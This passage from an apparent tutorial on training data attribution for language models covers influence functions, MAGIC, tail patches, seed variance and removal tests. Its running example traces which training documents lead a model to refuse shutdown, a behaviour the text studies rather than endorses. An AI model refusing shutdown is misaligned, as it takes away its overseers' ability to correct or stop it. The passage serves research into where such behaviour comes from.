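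That list is more convincing, but partly because of how v was chosen. Retraining provides better evidence. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned new models on the rest and had another language model rate how evil their answers were. Concept-based scores gave better results than standard influence functions on all four datasets.

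The advantage was less clear on real conversations with an assistant. When Kowal and colleagues kept only a very small share of the data, the concept-based score did slightly worse than the standard one, though within the error bars. The best overall method on these conversations was much simpler: it measures how strongly each example activates the direction v and uses no gradients.

A concept-based score also requires a researcher to choose the concept first. If they scored documents by their effect on a "survival instinct" direction, stories about survival would probably rank high whether or not they had contributed to the shutdown refusal. The choice of concept needs its own test, such as checking that the direction is active when the model refuses to shut down and inactive when it agrees to in similar words.

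### Documents that share a procedure

A document can teach a model how to solve a problem without containing the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to look for such documents for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by estimated influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

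The factual and reasoning questions produced different top documents. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Instead, they found methods. Code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents contained a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line from any two points.

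A document that shows how to calculate slopes should help with every slope question, whatever the numbers. Consistent with this, documents with high influence scores for one slope question also tended to score high for the others. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. This complicates the earlier advice to be suspicious of documents that appear on many lists, because a document that ranks high for twenty slope questions and nothing else may be a real cause of the model's answers.

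Ruis and colleagues tested several other explanations:

1. The slope questions might share documents only because they look alike. The researchers wrote control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared. Some of the original correlation did seem to come from the formatting of the reasoning steps.
2. The answers might have been missing from the 5 million documents. A search of a random subset found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the top 500.
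3. The researchers might have seen only the answers they expected. They drew up keywords for each question, asked a larger model, Command R+, to search the top 500 documents separately, and read the matches themselves. Command R+ found every answer that the keyword search had found, and more.
4. The scores might not track causes at all. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension examples, removed 2,000 and repeated the training five times. Accuracy averaged 57 percent after random removals and 38 percent after removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest.

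The last check supports the method in general but doesn't test the slope documents, because nobody retrained the Command R models without them. The 5 million documents were only a sample, so the most influential ones may be missing, though Ruis and colleagues doubt that the models rely on rare documents for such simple arithmetic.

Some results in the rankings don't fit the explanation. For the reasoning question whose influence was most concentrated in a few documents, the top document was unrelated to the prompt. Code was also overrepresented both among the documents that made the reasoning most likely and among those that made it least likely. This suggests that code strongly affects these answers, but not that it always helps.

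### Could a reader find a link to anything?

Once "related" can mean sharing a pronoun, a country or a method, it may be possible to connect almost any document to almost any query. Many English sentences contain "his", for example. A story about a man dying of thirst fits the shutdown refusal because both involve survival, but much of fiction involves survival too. Sindlinger and colleagues are open to this objection because they drew up their categories after reading the top-ranked sentences and do not say how often random sentences would fit them.

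Even methods that use no information about the model can produce plausible results. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compared attribution methods for image generators with general-purpose image encoders, which rank training images only by how similar they look to the output. The encoders' top images also made sense, and the methods differed little at the top of their rankings. Kowal and colleagues warn that people who explain a ranking by reading its first few examples can miss patterns and see what they expect.

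The objection is a good reason not to rely on informal reading, but it can be tested. Before looking at the ranking, a researcher can define categories that state what would count as support. For the shutdown query, these might be a character who resists being killed or switched off, a conversation with a machine, a phrase shared with the answer, and none of these. The researcher then mixes the top-ranked documents with random ones of similar length and type, and asks people who haven't seen the ranking to categorize them all.

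Suppose the raters find support in 12 of the 20 top-ranked documents. If they also find it in 9 of 20 random ones, this is very weak evidence that the ranking favors supporting documents, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. If they find it in only 2 of the random ones, the probability of a gap at least that large by chance falls to about one in 900. The raters need the random documents to distinguish these cases, because the top-ranked count is the same in both.

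Two other comparison groups are useful. Top-ranked documents from an unrelated query show whether the raters are responding to this query or to the kind of text that usually ranks high. Documents chosen by BM25 or by similarity of meaning show how much of the apparent support a method could find without using the model.

Language models can rate documents for relevance when there are too many for people to read. *LoRIF* (2026) used one as a judge to score the top document for each of 1,000 queries per model against fixed criteria. *LoRIF* cautions that the judge may be biased and doesn't treat its scores as a substitute for tests that change the training data or the model.

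Raters can also miss real support. In the rankings of Ruis and colleagues, answers to factual questions often appeared in languages other than English, such as Spanish and Portuguese, and a rater who reads only English might have marked those documents as irrelevant.

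## Checking whether the ranking survives another training run

Training the same model with another seed might change which documents rank highest, even if raters agree that the original top-ranked documents support the answer. The scores may misestimate the documents' effects in a given run, or the effects themselves may differ between runs. A perfect estimator would remove the estimation errors but not the real variation between runs.

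This variation appears even in a very small model. Its only parameter is a number θ that starts at 0, and training takes two steps, each moving θ halfway towards one of the training numbers, 2 and 5. If the 2 comes first, θ goes to 1 and then to 3. Skipping the 2 would give 2.5, so the 2 raised the result by 0.5. If the 5 comes first, θ goes to 2.5 and then down to 2.25, so the 2 lowered the result by 0.25. Even an error-free estimator would give the 2 a positive score in one run and a negative score in the other.

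Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the two kinds of noise with a formula. Let f be the output of a newly trained model and f̂ a prediction of it from the training data. Averaged over seeds, the squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second, which is the variance between seeds and is the same for every method. In the two-step model, the outputs are 3 and 2.25, so the best single prediction is their mean, 2.625. That prediction is off by 0.375 whichever number comes first.

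### How often an effect stands out from seed noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured real leave-one-out effects to find out how much they vary between runs. They used image classifiers with training sets small enough to remove each image in turn and retrain. They repeated the training with ten seeds and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 versions of the model with a given image and 50 without it.

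Pairing every version from one group with every version from the other gives 2,500 differences in the loss on a test image. The average of these differences is the training image's mean effect, and their spread shows how much the effect depends on the run. A t-test gives a small p-value when the mean is large relative to the spread. The table shows p-values averaged over all pairs of training and test images, except for the set of 60,000 digits, where the average is over a sample of 1,000 pairs.

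| Model and training data | Varied between runs | Real effects | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, 150 digits | Data order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small convolutional network, 150 digits | Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.003 |
| Small convolutional network, 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.356 |
| Small convolutional network, 60,000 digits | Initial weights | 0.761 | 0.464 | 0.247 |
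| Vision transformer with LoRA, 150 digits | Data order | 0.786 | 0.369 | 0.093 |

With 150 training digits and fixed initial weights, almost every training image had a consistent effect on every test image. In the other settings, only a minority of effects stood out from the noise. Nguyen and colleagues describe such effects as rare, but show the exact shares only in histograms. They found some in every experiment with a convolutional network and practically none with the vision transformer.

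The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than for counting real effects. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages above 0.69 suggest that this test is too strict. This may be because the runs with and without an image started from the same initial weights. Noise that both runs share would cancel in the mean effect but still add to the spread.

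The average scores from the influence function and the other estimators did not correlate with the average real effects. But for most estimators, including the influence function, the spread of the scores did track the spread of the real effects, so a score that changes a lot between runs suggests that the real effect may also be unstable. Gradient cosine, the gradient dot product with both gradients scaled to length 1, was the exception. When the initial weights varied, its scores for the 150 digits stayed very consistent even though the real effects did not. Nguyen and colleagues call such estimates overconfident.

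### Influence on a distribution of models

Averaging over seeds treats the variation as a nuisance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, make it part of the definition of influence. They treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and define a document's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without the document. If X is the output of a model trained with the document and Y the output of one trained without it, the difference can take several forms:

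- mean influence, E[X] − E[Y]
- variance influence, Var(Y) − Var(X)
- Wasserstein influence, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the log-probability of the shutdown refusal is −41, −40 and −39 in three runs that include a certain story, and −46, −40 and −34 in three runs without it. Both means are −40, so the story's mean influence is zero, but the log-probability varies much less in the models trained on the story. Someone asking why these models refuse so consistently would want to find that story, but averaging over seeds would miss it.

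Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task. Removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also retrained two small networks on random subsets of the data and ranked the subsets by influence. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by variance influence shared 8 percent of their subsets in one network and 11 percent in the other, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. The top tenths by mean and Wasserstein influence shared more, 47 and 54 percent.

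This view offers another explanation for the poor leave-one-out results discussed earlier. On a regression task about concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted leave-one-out effects by unrolled differentiation, which tracks how a small change in one example's weight carries through every training step. The predictions had a correlation near 0 with individual retraining runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds. The effects were real but tiny compared with the differences between seeds.

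Nguyen and colleagues didn't find this recovery in their experiments, where the averages still failed to match. Ten seeds may have been too few, or the influence functions they tested may be less accurate than unrolled differentiation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two methods converge under certain assumptions, and they measured a correlation of about 0.9 between them late in training. But the proof requires training to settle at a local minimum, so it doesn't cover models that haven't converged.

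### Following one run backwards

Seed noise matters less to someone who wants to explain one particular model. If the initial weights, data order and all other chance choices stay fixed, the variance term in the formula is zero and the output depends only on the data. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model data attribution. Their method, MAGIC, gives each document a weight of 1 and calculates exactly how the final output would respond to a small change in that weight:

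1. Train the model and save enough of its intermediate states to reconstruct the run.
2. At the end, calculate how the output responds to each of the model's parameters.
3. Go back one step and reload the model's state and the batch of documents used there. Calculate how much each document in the batch affected the output through that update.
4. Calculate how the output responds to the state before the update, and repeat the third step from there until the start of training.
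5. Add up each document's contributions from all the steps.

In the two-step model with the 2 first, the last step used the 5 and moved θ from 1 to 3, so the 5 has an influence of 2. That step moves θ halfway to 5, so it halves the effect of any earlier change. The 2 moved θ by 1 in the first step, so its influence on the final θ is 0.5. Each influence equals the change in the final θ when we skip that number.

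In larger models the response is curved, so the exact slope gives only an approximate answer for a full removal. To measure MAGIC's accuracy, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and compared the predicted losses with the real ones. With 1 percent of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA. The best existing methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed as much as 20 percent of the data. It could also be lower when the top-ranked documents are deleted together, since that changes the output more than a random deletion of the same size.

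The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. TRAK, for example, averages over several models to estimate the behaviour of a typical run, but this test evaluates it on a single run.

For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, that is about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for a single query, but their computation hardly increases with more queries, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison for this reason. Scoring their 354 reflexive queries separately would have taken as much computation as 1,062 to 1,770 training runs.

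For a pretrained model, even one query would take as much compute as several pretraining runs, so MAGIC is more practical for fine-tuning. It also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in a document's weight don't change the output abruptly. Many standard training routines are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand usually fix this, but the method then can't attribute anything to the documents used in those steps.

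### Errors that remain when a score follows the training run

Methods that need less compute also follow the training run but approximate parts of it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sort the errors of these methods into three groups. Some arise because the formula doesn't match the way the model was trained. Others come from replacing a curved response with a straight line. The rest come from rounding and small differences between GPU calculations. These are minor and affect retraining too.

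The worst mismatch they found was in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most trajectory-based methods, including TracIn, assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights by the gradient times the learning rate. But developers usually train language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. As a result, a document affects later updates directly, and each weight gets its own step size.

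Deng and colleagues derived a version of the score for AdamW and compared it with one that assumes SGD. To measure the true effect, they left an example out of a single training step and repeated the rest of the run unchanged. The table shows some of the rank correlations between the scores and these effects.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Score assuming SGD | Score for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
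| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer improved the scores in every case, but they were still poor at high learning rates, where larger updates make the straight-line approximation less accurate. The errors also build up over the remaining steps. On MNIST, the AdamW score ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly near the end of training but much less accurately near the beginning. A ranking that compares documents from the first and last days of training therefore mixes scores of very different reliability.

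Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the size of this error for each example without retraining. On small MNIST networks, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error.

The results from Deng and colleagues suggest computing such scores with the optimizer actually used in training, replaying the recorded batches and learning rates, and limiting the horizon, the number of training steps the score covers, when the learning rate is high. In their data selection experiments on MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001. A short horizon makes the score more accurate, but the score then estimates an example's effect over the next few steps, not its effect on the finished model. Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, which avoids the optimizer mismatch but still uses a linear approximation to predict the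 effect of removing training data.

### Five seeds and 118 Wikipedia passages

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, give a useful example of how to report a ranking when seeds matter. They studied a group of volunteers who add sourced material on animal welfare to Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia text. Then they used MAGIC to score all 236 documents against 80 queries about the animal welfare records of companies, politicians and other subjects. As a control, they used 90 general queries about the same subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has.

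Earlier pilot work had suggested that scores from a single seed could be noisy in a way that the usual validation doesn't reveal. The experiments therefore used five seeds for each set of queries, each with a different random data order. In all ten runs, the validation found a rank correlation of 1.00 between the predicted and actual effects of removing subsets of the data. The rankings of individual documents still changed from seed to seed. The validation showed that MAGIC was accurate for each run, but it did not test whether the rankings would stay the same in another run.

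The researchers pooled the five seeds to draw conclusions about groups of documents. For the animal welfare queries, all of the top ten documents came from the volunteers' passages in every seed, compared with only four to six for the general queries. A random ranking would fill the top ten with volunteers' passages about once in 1,250 lists.

For single documents, they reported only those that reached the top ten in at least three of the five seeds. A restaurant's section on its promise to phase out battery-cage eggs reached it in four seeds, and four other named passages reached it in three. If each seed's top ten were drawn at random from the volunteers' passages, we would expect about 0.6 passages to appear three or more times, and 0.03 to appear four or more times. Five passages is well above 0.6, although one of those with three appearances could easily be there by chance.

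The control texts were not about animal welfare, so the group result shows only that text on the topic influenced predictions on the topic. It doesn't show that the volunteers' wording mattered, and Brazilek and colleagues suggest testing this with animal welfare text by other writers. They are affiliated with animal welfare organisations. They also measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot tells its users. These limits affect what the ranking means, but the way they handled the seeds would work for any topic.

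### Repeating a ranking and measuring agreement

A ranking that comes from a single run can be checked as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim is about one model or about what the training procedure tends to produce, since other seeds can't refute a claim about one model.
2. Repeat the estimate on the same final weights with different random choices, such as the directions used to compress gradients. Any change in the scores is estimation error.
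3. Repeat the training with about five seeds, and score the same candidate documents each time. Include several late checkpoints from each run, but count their agreement as weaker evidence, because they share nearly all of their training.
4. For each pair of seeds, count how many documents the top lists share and calculate the rank correlation.
5. Compare the overlap with what chance and unrelated queries produce.
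6. Report the documents that recur, with the number of seeds and the mean and spread of their scores.

The second and third steps together separate noise in the estimate from variation between training runs. Suppose a document's score has a standard deviation of 0.01 when only the estimate is repeated and 0.03 across seeds. If the two sources are independent, the variation between runs has a standard deviation of √(0.03² − 0.01²), or about 0.028, so a better estimator would hardly help. If repeating only the estimate gave a standard deviation of 0.028 instead, improving the estimator would help more than training with extra seeds.

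Two random lists of k documents from a corpus of N share k²/N documents on average. For lists of 100 from 1 million documents, that is 0.01 shared documents, so an overlap of even two or three is far above chance. Chance overlap is higher in a smaller pool. It is 1 document for lists of 100 from 10,000 candidates, and 0.42 for top-ten lists from the 236 documents in the Wikipedia study.

Overlap between runs can easily exceed this figure, because artefacts such as documents with large gradients can recur in every run. Unrelated queries give a stricter comparison. Suppose the top 100 lists for the shutdown query share 40 documents on average between seeds. If they also share 38 with the lists for a geography question, most of the agreement comes from documents that rank high for both queries.

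Rank correlation is also easy to misread. Over the whole corpus, it mostly reflects the many documents with scores near zero, whose order doesn't matter. Restricting it to documents that reached the top in at least one run pushes the correlation down, and can make it negative, because a document that ranked low in one run is included only if it ranked high in another. Choosing the documents beforehand is safer, for example by taking the top few thousand from a separate run.

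Training a large pretrained model five times is usually impractical. The best substitute may be to retrain a smaller model or repeat only the fine-tuning stage, but the seed noise there may differ from that of the full model. Reliably testing the effect of removing documents may also take more runs than checking whether a ranking is stable.

Agreement between seeds is not evidence that the scores are right. Averaging over runs cancels random errors, but a score that assumes the wrong optimizer is wrong in the same way every time. In the experiment with 150 digits, gradient cosine looked far more certain than the real effects justified. BM25 would return the same 100 documents for every seed, because its scores don't depend on the model.

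## Cheaper interventions to try before full retraining

A ranking can stay the same across seeds and still be wrong, so the next step is to change the model's training on a top-ranked document and check whether its output changes. Retraining without the document is the most direct test, but several others start from an existing model and need less compute, in one case only a single training step.

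### One more training step

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called a tail patch in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single retrieved document using the pretraining settings, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. A rise is evidence of the document's influence, provided random documents don't produce the same rise. The counterfactual is a model trained on the document one extra time, at the end.

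Their largest model had 8 billion parameters and trained for two epochs on the English part of C4, a web corpus with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked all the passages using a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". They then tail-patched the ten highest-ranked passages separately and averaged the results. A language model judged whether each passage stated the fact.

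The table compares TrackStar with BM25, Gecko (which ranks passages by similarity of meaning), and two simpler gradient methods. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the highest-ranked passage that states the fact is first in the list, ½ if it is second, and so on.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts stated in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
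| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had 2.5 times as much effect on the model. The same thing happened in a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences instead. Sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, BM25's sentences by 0.41 and TrackStar's by 0.90.

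Judging these rankings by relevance would therefore favor the one whose documents affect the model less. For the statement that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, TrackStar's top passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson who married a Sofia Johansdotter. The record doesn't state the fact, but it could strengthen the link between such names and Sweden. Other top passages look like noise. For the statement that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. A good average for the method doesn't rule out that this passage is noise, so the passage needs its own tail patch.

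The tail-patch comparison is biased toward gradient methods, because the gradient dot product estimates the effect of one more training step, which is close to what the tail patch measures. But a gradient method also did better in the retraining experiment on FTRACE-TREX, where removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered accuracy far more than removing those BM25 selected.

The gradient dot product's poor result is surprising, because the score estimates the effect of a single training step. Chang and colleagues found that without scaling gradients to equal length, long irrelevant passages with large gradients often rank high. The optimizer may limit how far such gradients move the weights, in which case the score overestimates the effect of the real step. A tail patch is therefore a useful check on the paper-craft tutorial that topped the gradient-dot-product list for the shutdown query.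 If one step on the tutorial doesn't raise the probability of the refusal, the tutorial fails even the test closest to the score that ranked it first. A failed tail patch is weaker evidence against an EK-FAC score, which estimates the effect after the weights have settled again.

A rise of 2 points is also not an estimate of what the document contributed during training, because the whole step in a tail patch is based on one document, while each pretraining step used a batch of 1,024 sequences.

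A small rise in the answer's probability may only mean that the answer was already likely. Sentences that state the fact raised that probability by 1.10 points when the model had been getting the fact wrong, but by only 0.32 points when it had been getting it right.

*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version of patching that puts the top-ranked documents into one batch and measures the change in log-probability after one training step. This tests the documents as a group, so it can't show which one was responsible.

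*LoRIF* used tail patches to compare attribution methods on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which were too large to retrain repeatedly. On GPT-2, where retraining was possible, methods with better tail-patch scores also tended to predict the effects of retraining better, except for RepSim. This supports using the tail patch to choose a method, but the scores are averaged over hundreds of queries, so errors on individual documents can cancel out.

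### Fine-tuning on one example and testing many outputs

Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, used a similar intervention but measured its effect on many outputs. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on one short text at a time and recorded the change in loss on every other text in the set. Each fine-tuning run took less than a second.

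The learning rate, 0.000001, was chosen by trying a range of values. If the rate is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, noise swamps the effect, but there is a stable range in between. It makes sense to require that a top-ranked document's effect keep its sign throughout that range.

The texts used invented words, so the model could not have already learned the statements. After training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev", the model was hardly more likely to produce "a klarbu has a greev", and the probability of that sentence's negation hardly changed either. Influence depended strongly on the particular words and only weakly on meaning.

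Some texts affected almost every output, and some outputs became more likely after training on almost any text. Training on even a sentence about frogs and toads hibernating in winter slightly lowered the loss on the invented statements.

A test of one document therefore needs both other documents and other completions as controls. Suppose one training step on the Hal scene raises the log-probability of the shutdown refusal by 0.030 nats and that of an agreeing answer by 0.026. A step on a scene from an unrelated novel raises them by 0.022 and 0.021. The Hal scene thus raises refusal by 0.004 more than agreement, and the unrelated scene raises it by 0.001 more. The difference between these gaps is 0.003, so only 0.003 of the original 0.030 is specific to both this document and this answer.

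With those controls, a positive result is evidence that further training on this document would make this model more likely to refuse. The counterfactual is the same as for the tail patch, except that the researcher chooses the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Training on the output and rescoring the documents

The intervention can also run in reverse, by training on the output and measuring the effect on the training texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model, one for ten steps that make the output more probable and the other for ten steps that make it less probable. A curvature correction limits the damage to the rest of what the model has learned. The method then ranks every training text by how much its loss differs between the two copies.

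The reasoning is that a document's effect on an output should match the output's effect on the document. For small steps with the same curvature correction, the two effects match because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. Real training steps may break this symmetry. Matelsky and colleagues found that influences between texts in Phi-3 were generally asymmetric.

Ranking a whole corpus requires two full passes through it for each query, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for the largest models. Rescoring a few hundred candidates takes much less compute, because after the 20 steps on the output, one only has to measure each candidate's loss under each copy of the model.

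The published score ignores the direction of the effect. Suppose a document's loss is 2.90 in the copy trained towards the output and 2.96 in the copy trained away from it. Making the output more likely also makes the document more likely, so the document probably supports the output. If the losses were swapped, the document would oppose the output, but its score would still be 0.06. Anyone looking for causes should keep the sign and count only documents whose loss is lower in the first copy. Even then, the counterfactual is only a small change to the finished model.

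The researchers trained one small GPT-2-type model on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and another on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. To compare methods, they took one training step on the top-ranked texts together and measured how much the output's probability changed, again ignoring the direction. The table shows the average change for the top ten texts, as a percentage of the original probability.

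| How the texts were chosen | Wikipedia model | Gutenberg model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Bidirectional method | 77.7 | 355.1 |

The bidirectional method did best here, but BM25 easily beat TrackStar, the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found. The models were much smaller than in that study, the outputs were whole generated passages instead of short answers, and TrackStar was run without its query-specific correction. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so the earlier result doesn't show that TrackStar's documents will affect every model more than BM25's.

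In the Gutenberg model, one step on ten random passages changed the output's probability by 50%. Over a 100-token passage, a 50% rise is only about 0.004 nats per token. A large percentage change in the probability of a long output is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the change that random documents produce.

Berdoz and colleagues also removed the top-ranked texts for four Gutenberg outputs and retrained. Removing the bidirectional method's top-ranked texts raised the loss more than removing those from BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This suggests that the method finds texts that matter in training, although four outputs from one very small model are limited evidence.

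### Removing documents from a late branch

Unlike the earlier tests, a branched removal takes documents out of training. The researcher loads a checkpoint saved before training ended, continues training once with the suspect documents and once without them, and compares the two models. The run without them should include replacement documents so that both runs take the same number of steps. If removing the suspects makes the completion less likely than removing random documents does, that is evidence that the suspects are real causes. The test only measures the effect of removing them from the last part of training, because everything before the checkpoint is unchanged.

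*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used branches to test MAGIC scores on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters. The training data was half web text and half arithmetic in four formats. The target skill was solving 200 problems that required an addition and then a multiplication, an order that never appeared in training.

The researchers started 100-step branches at four stages of the larger model's learning. They removed subsets of the data and compared the actual changes in loss with MAGIC's predictions. The median rank correlation was at least 0.99 at three stages and at least 0.86 at the fourth. On the smaller model, it fell to −0.08 in a 400-step branch, although the batch size may also have contributed. Over the full run, it was only 0.17 to 0.22, even after they prevented the calculation from overflowing.

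An accurate result for one branch also didn't carry over to others. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlations between rankings of the same blocks of text ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Any general conclusion about a document therefore requires branches with several data orders.

Groups of documents gave more stable results. In another experiment, the researchers started each run from a checkpoint that could solve 17 of the 200 problems. They trained for eight epochs without 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks, using three seeds for each kind of removal.

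| Blocks removed | Problems solved afterwards, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 143.7 |

The model needed the worked examples to succeed on this test in these branches. But the examples used the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them for the format as well as the arithmetic.

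The choice of checkpoint affects what a branch can measure. Removing the documents that taught a behaviour may change little if the model had already learned it by the checkpoint. Even with an earlier checkpoint, the branch doesn't measure the effect of the training before it. Lee and colleagues gave two of the smaller models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The one pretrained on code solved 130 problems afterwards, compared with 26 for the one pretrained on web text. A branch starting with the arithmetic training would not measure the effect of pretraining on code.

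### Removing documents from a smaller model

Another option is to train a small proxy model from scratch, with and without the suspect documents. This tests their effect over the whole of training, and a small model trains quickly enough to repeat the comparison with several seeds. If removing the suspect documents lowers the completion's probability more than removing random documents does, that is evidence that they contribute to the completion. However, their effect on the proxy may differ from their effect on the original model.

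The experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues show how much this can matter. They used a larger network for their largest corpus. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy on each grammatical property fell when they filtered out the sentences with that property.

| Property | 68 million tokens | 130 million tokens | 5.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 23.2 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
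| Wh-islands | 9.2 | 2.5 | 14.2 |
| Negative polarity items | 16.0 | 15.0 | 32.0 |
| Reflexives | −3.6 (a gain) | 2.7 | 25.1 |

A test on the smallest corpus would have suggested that the reflexive sentences had little or no effect, although removing them from the largest corpus made a big difference. It would also have greatly overstated the importance of the sentences with existential "there". Each figure comes from a single pair of training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

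A proxy is only useful if it already shows the behaviour being studied. With 68 million tokens, the full model got just 21.8 percent of the wh-island pairs right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so there was no correct behaviour to trace. A small proxy for the shutdown refusal would have a similar problem. The top-ranked documents for the 810-million-parameter model mostly shared phrases with the query, and we would learn little about a 52-billion-parameter model by removing the Hal scene from the training data of one that small.

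*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) notes that a smaller model can compute gradient-based scores for a larger one, and tests attribution on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Ranking documents with a smaller model takes less compute, but the ranking would still need to be tested by removing documents from the training data.

### Moving the finished model is not the same as having shaped it

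A document that moved the model in one direction during training can move the finished model in the other. In the earlier two-step model, which trains on 2 and then on 5, the 2 raised the final result by 0.5, to 3. But a tail patch on the 2 lowers the finished model from 3 to 2.5. The measured effect has the right size but the wrong sign, because the model was below 2 when it trained on that number and is now above it.

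Repetition causes a different error. If a corpus contains a thousand near-copies of a passage, a tail patch on any one of them may raise the answer's probability, but removing that copy from training might change nothing, because the model would still learn the same thing from the others. Training on later documents can also erase an early document's effect, which a tail patch would restore.

A document can pass this test without having been in the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment by Chang and colleagues, the sentences TrackStar chose raised the answers' probabilities even though they came from outside C4, although that web corpus may have contained copies of some of them. The result shows that those sentences could teach the model something, but it doesn't establish that they had done so during the original training.

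Removing documents from a branched run or from a proxy model's training avoids part of this problem because it changes training itself. But a branched run keeps what the model learned before the checkpoint, and a proxy model goes through a different training run from the original model.

### When a cheap test is enough

Tests that use little compute are better for dropping candidate documents than for confirming that they are causes. A document that supposedly outranks nearly all of 10 million others should easily beat 200 random documents of similar length and type at raising the completion's probability. If it does no better than a typical control, there is little reason to use more compute on testing it individually. Before dropping it, it is worth repeating the tail patch at an earlier checkpoint, where the completion was less likely and had more room to rise. If the ranking came from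 EK-FAC, a short branch is a fairer test than a single step. Documents can also have a joint effect, so a weak candidate may still belong in a later test of the whole group.

A document with no special effect has a 1 in 201 chance of coming first against 200 controls, so among 20 such documents we would expect 0.1 to do so by luck. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation when a document beats all 200 controls, but the result leaves open whether the document mattered in training.

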